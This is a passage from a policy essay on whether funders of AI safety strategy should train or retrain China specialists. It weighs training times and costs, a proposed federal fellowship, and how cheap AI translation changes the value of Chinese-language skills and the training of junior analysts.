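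Knowledge of the Chinese government takes much longer to acquire. 80,000 Hours set a fairly modest standard for good knowledge of China, and even that required three years of studying China or living there. Learning the formal written language takes at least as long. Yuen Yuen Ang told Congress in 2022 that the United States should train analysts to interpret Chinese speeches and directives, and that doing so would take more than a few years. An American who began learning Chinese in 2027 would probably not be much use to a strategist until the 2030s.

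Whether that is soon enough depends on how quickly AI advances. If AI systems could build their successors by 2028, new students would be too late to help with the most important decisions, and funders should hire existing specialists. Schneider suggests paying academics' salaries so they can take time off from teaching. If advanced AI takes until the 2040s, as many researchers expect, a programme that starts now could produce several generations of specialists by then. Funders who expect advanced AI soon therefore have a reason to neglect the study of Chinese, even if they think China expertise is very valuable.

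If Khan, an intelligent outsider, could master semiconductor policy in two years, so could many people who already read Chinese and understand the party. Retraining them may be a cheaper way to find people who know both subjects. At Schneider's average salary of $100,000, two years of retraining would cost $200,000 per person, excluding overheads. Teaching an AI researcher enough about China would take longer and interrupt their technical work.

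Training large numbers of new specialists would require government money. China-US Focus' *America's China Expertise Gap as a Strategic Vulnerability* (2026), a commentary on the USCET report, proposes a federal fellowship for 1,000 Americans a year, with language training, time in China and public service afterwards. The fellowship would cost $150 million to $200 million a year ($150,000 to $200,000 per fellow). Even $150 million is more than all the grants in the table combined. The fellowship would also train far more people than AI safety strategy could use, so its value would depend mostly on trade, diplomacy and defence.

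Philanthropists could still influence how the government spends its money. Schneider says CSET's translations helped inspire a bill for a public translation service, and he thinks Congress would not have known such work was possible if CSET hadn't done it first. If philanthropists funded a small, well-run programme to teach China specialists about AI, an agency might copy it.

### What AI translation replaces

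In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Schneider asked funders for translation software designed for Chinese government documents. Respondents to the 2020 survey had also wanted more translations for analysts who can't read Chinese. Anyone can now get a readable English version of a State Council plan from an ordinary AI model within a minute or two. A strategist no longer needs years of study, or a grant to a think tank, to find out roughly what a Chinese document contains.

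AI translation reduces the value of language skill on its own. 80,000 Hours still lists Chinese-English translation as a possible career in AI safety, but it had already warned that full-time jobs would be hard to find, and AI has probably made them scarcer. Jeffrey Ding, who has translated Chinese writing on AI for years, pointed out that Chinese readers quickly get translations of Western articles, while English speakers see much less Chinese writing. AI could correct most of that imbalance at very low cost.

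Ang described collecting and translating documents as tedious, but thought the hardest part was knowing enough about their context to interpret them. A model might translate *anquan* correctly in nine sentences out of ten, but a reader who knows no Chinese couldn't tell which one was wrong. The reader could ask two models for translations and pay a specialist to check only the passages where they disagree. This would catch some mistakes, but not those that both models make. The reader would still have to know which documents to translate, and whether an "opinion" from the State Council matters more than a speech by its adviser.

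AI models can also help with these questions, because they are trained on a lot of writing about Chinese politics. Nobody has established how well their interpretations compare with a good specialist's, so the test proposed earlier should include them. They are least likely to replace specialists in work that depends on personal contact, such as having dinner with an official in Shanghai and noticing which question he avoids. A Chinese scientist is also unlikely to tell an AI model something she wouldn't put in writing.

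Cheap AI translation may also make it harder to train new specialists. Junior analysts have often learned to interpret Chinese documents by translating them for a senior colleague who corrected their mistakes. If think tanks give that work to AI, some of the 25 entry-level jobs a year may disappear. A funder who wants experienced analysts in the 2030s may have to pay young people to translate documents as training, even if nobody needs the translations.
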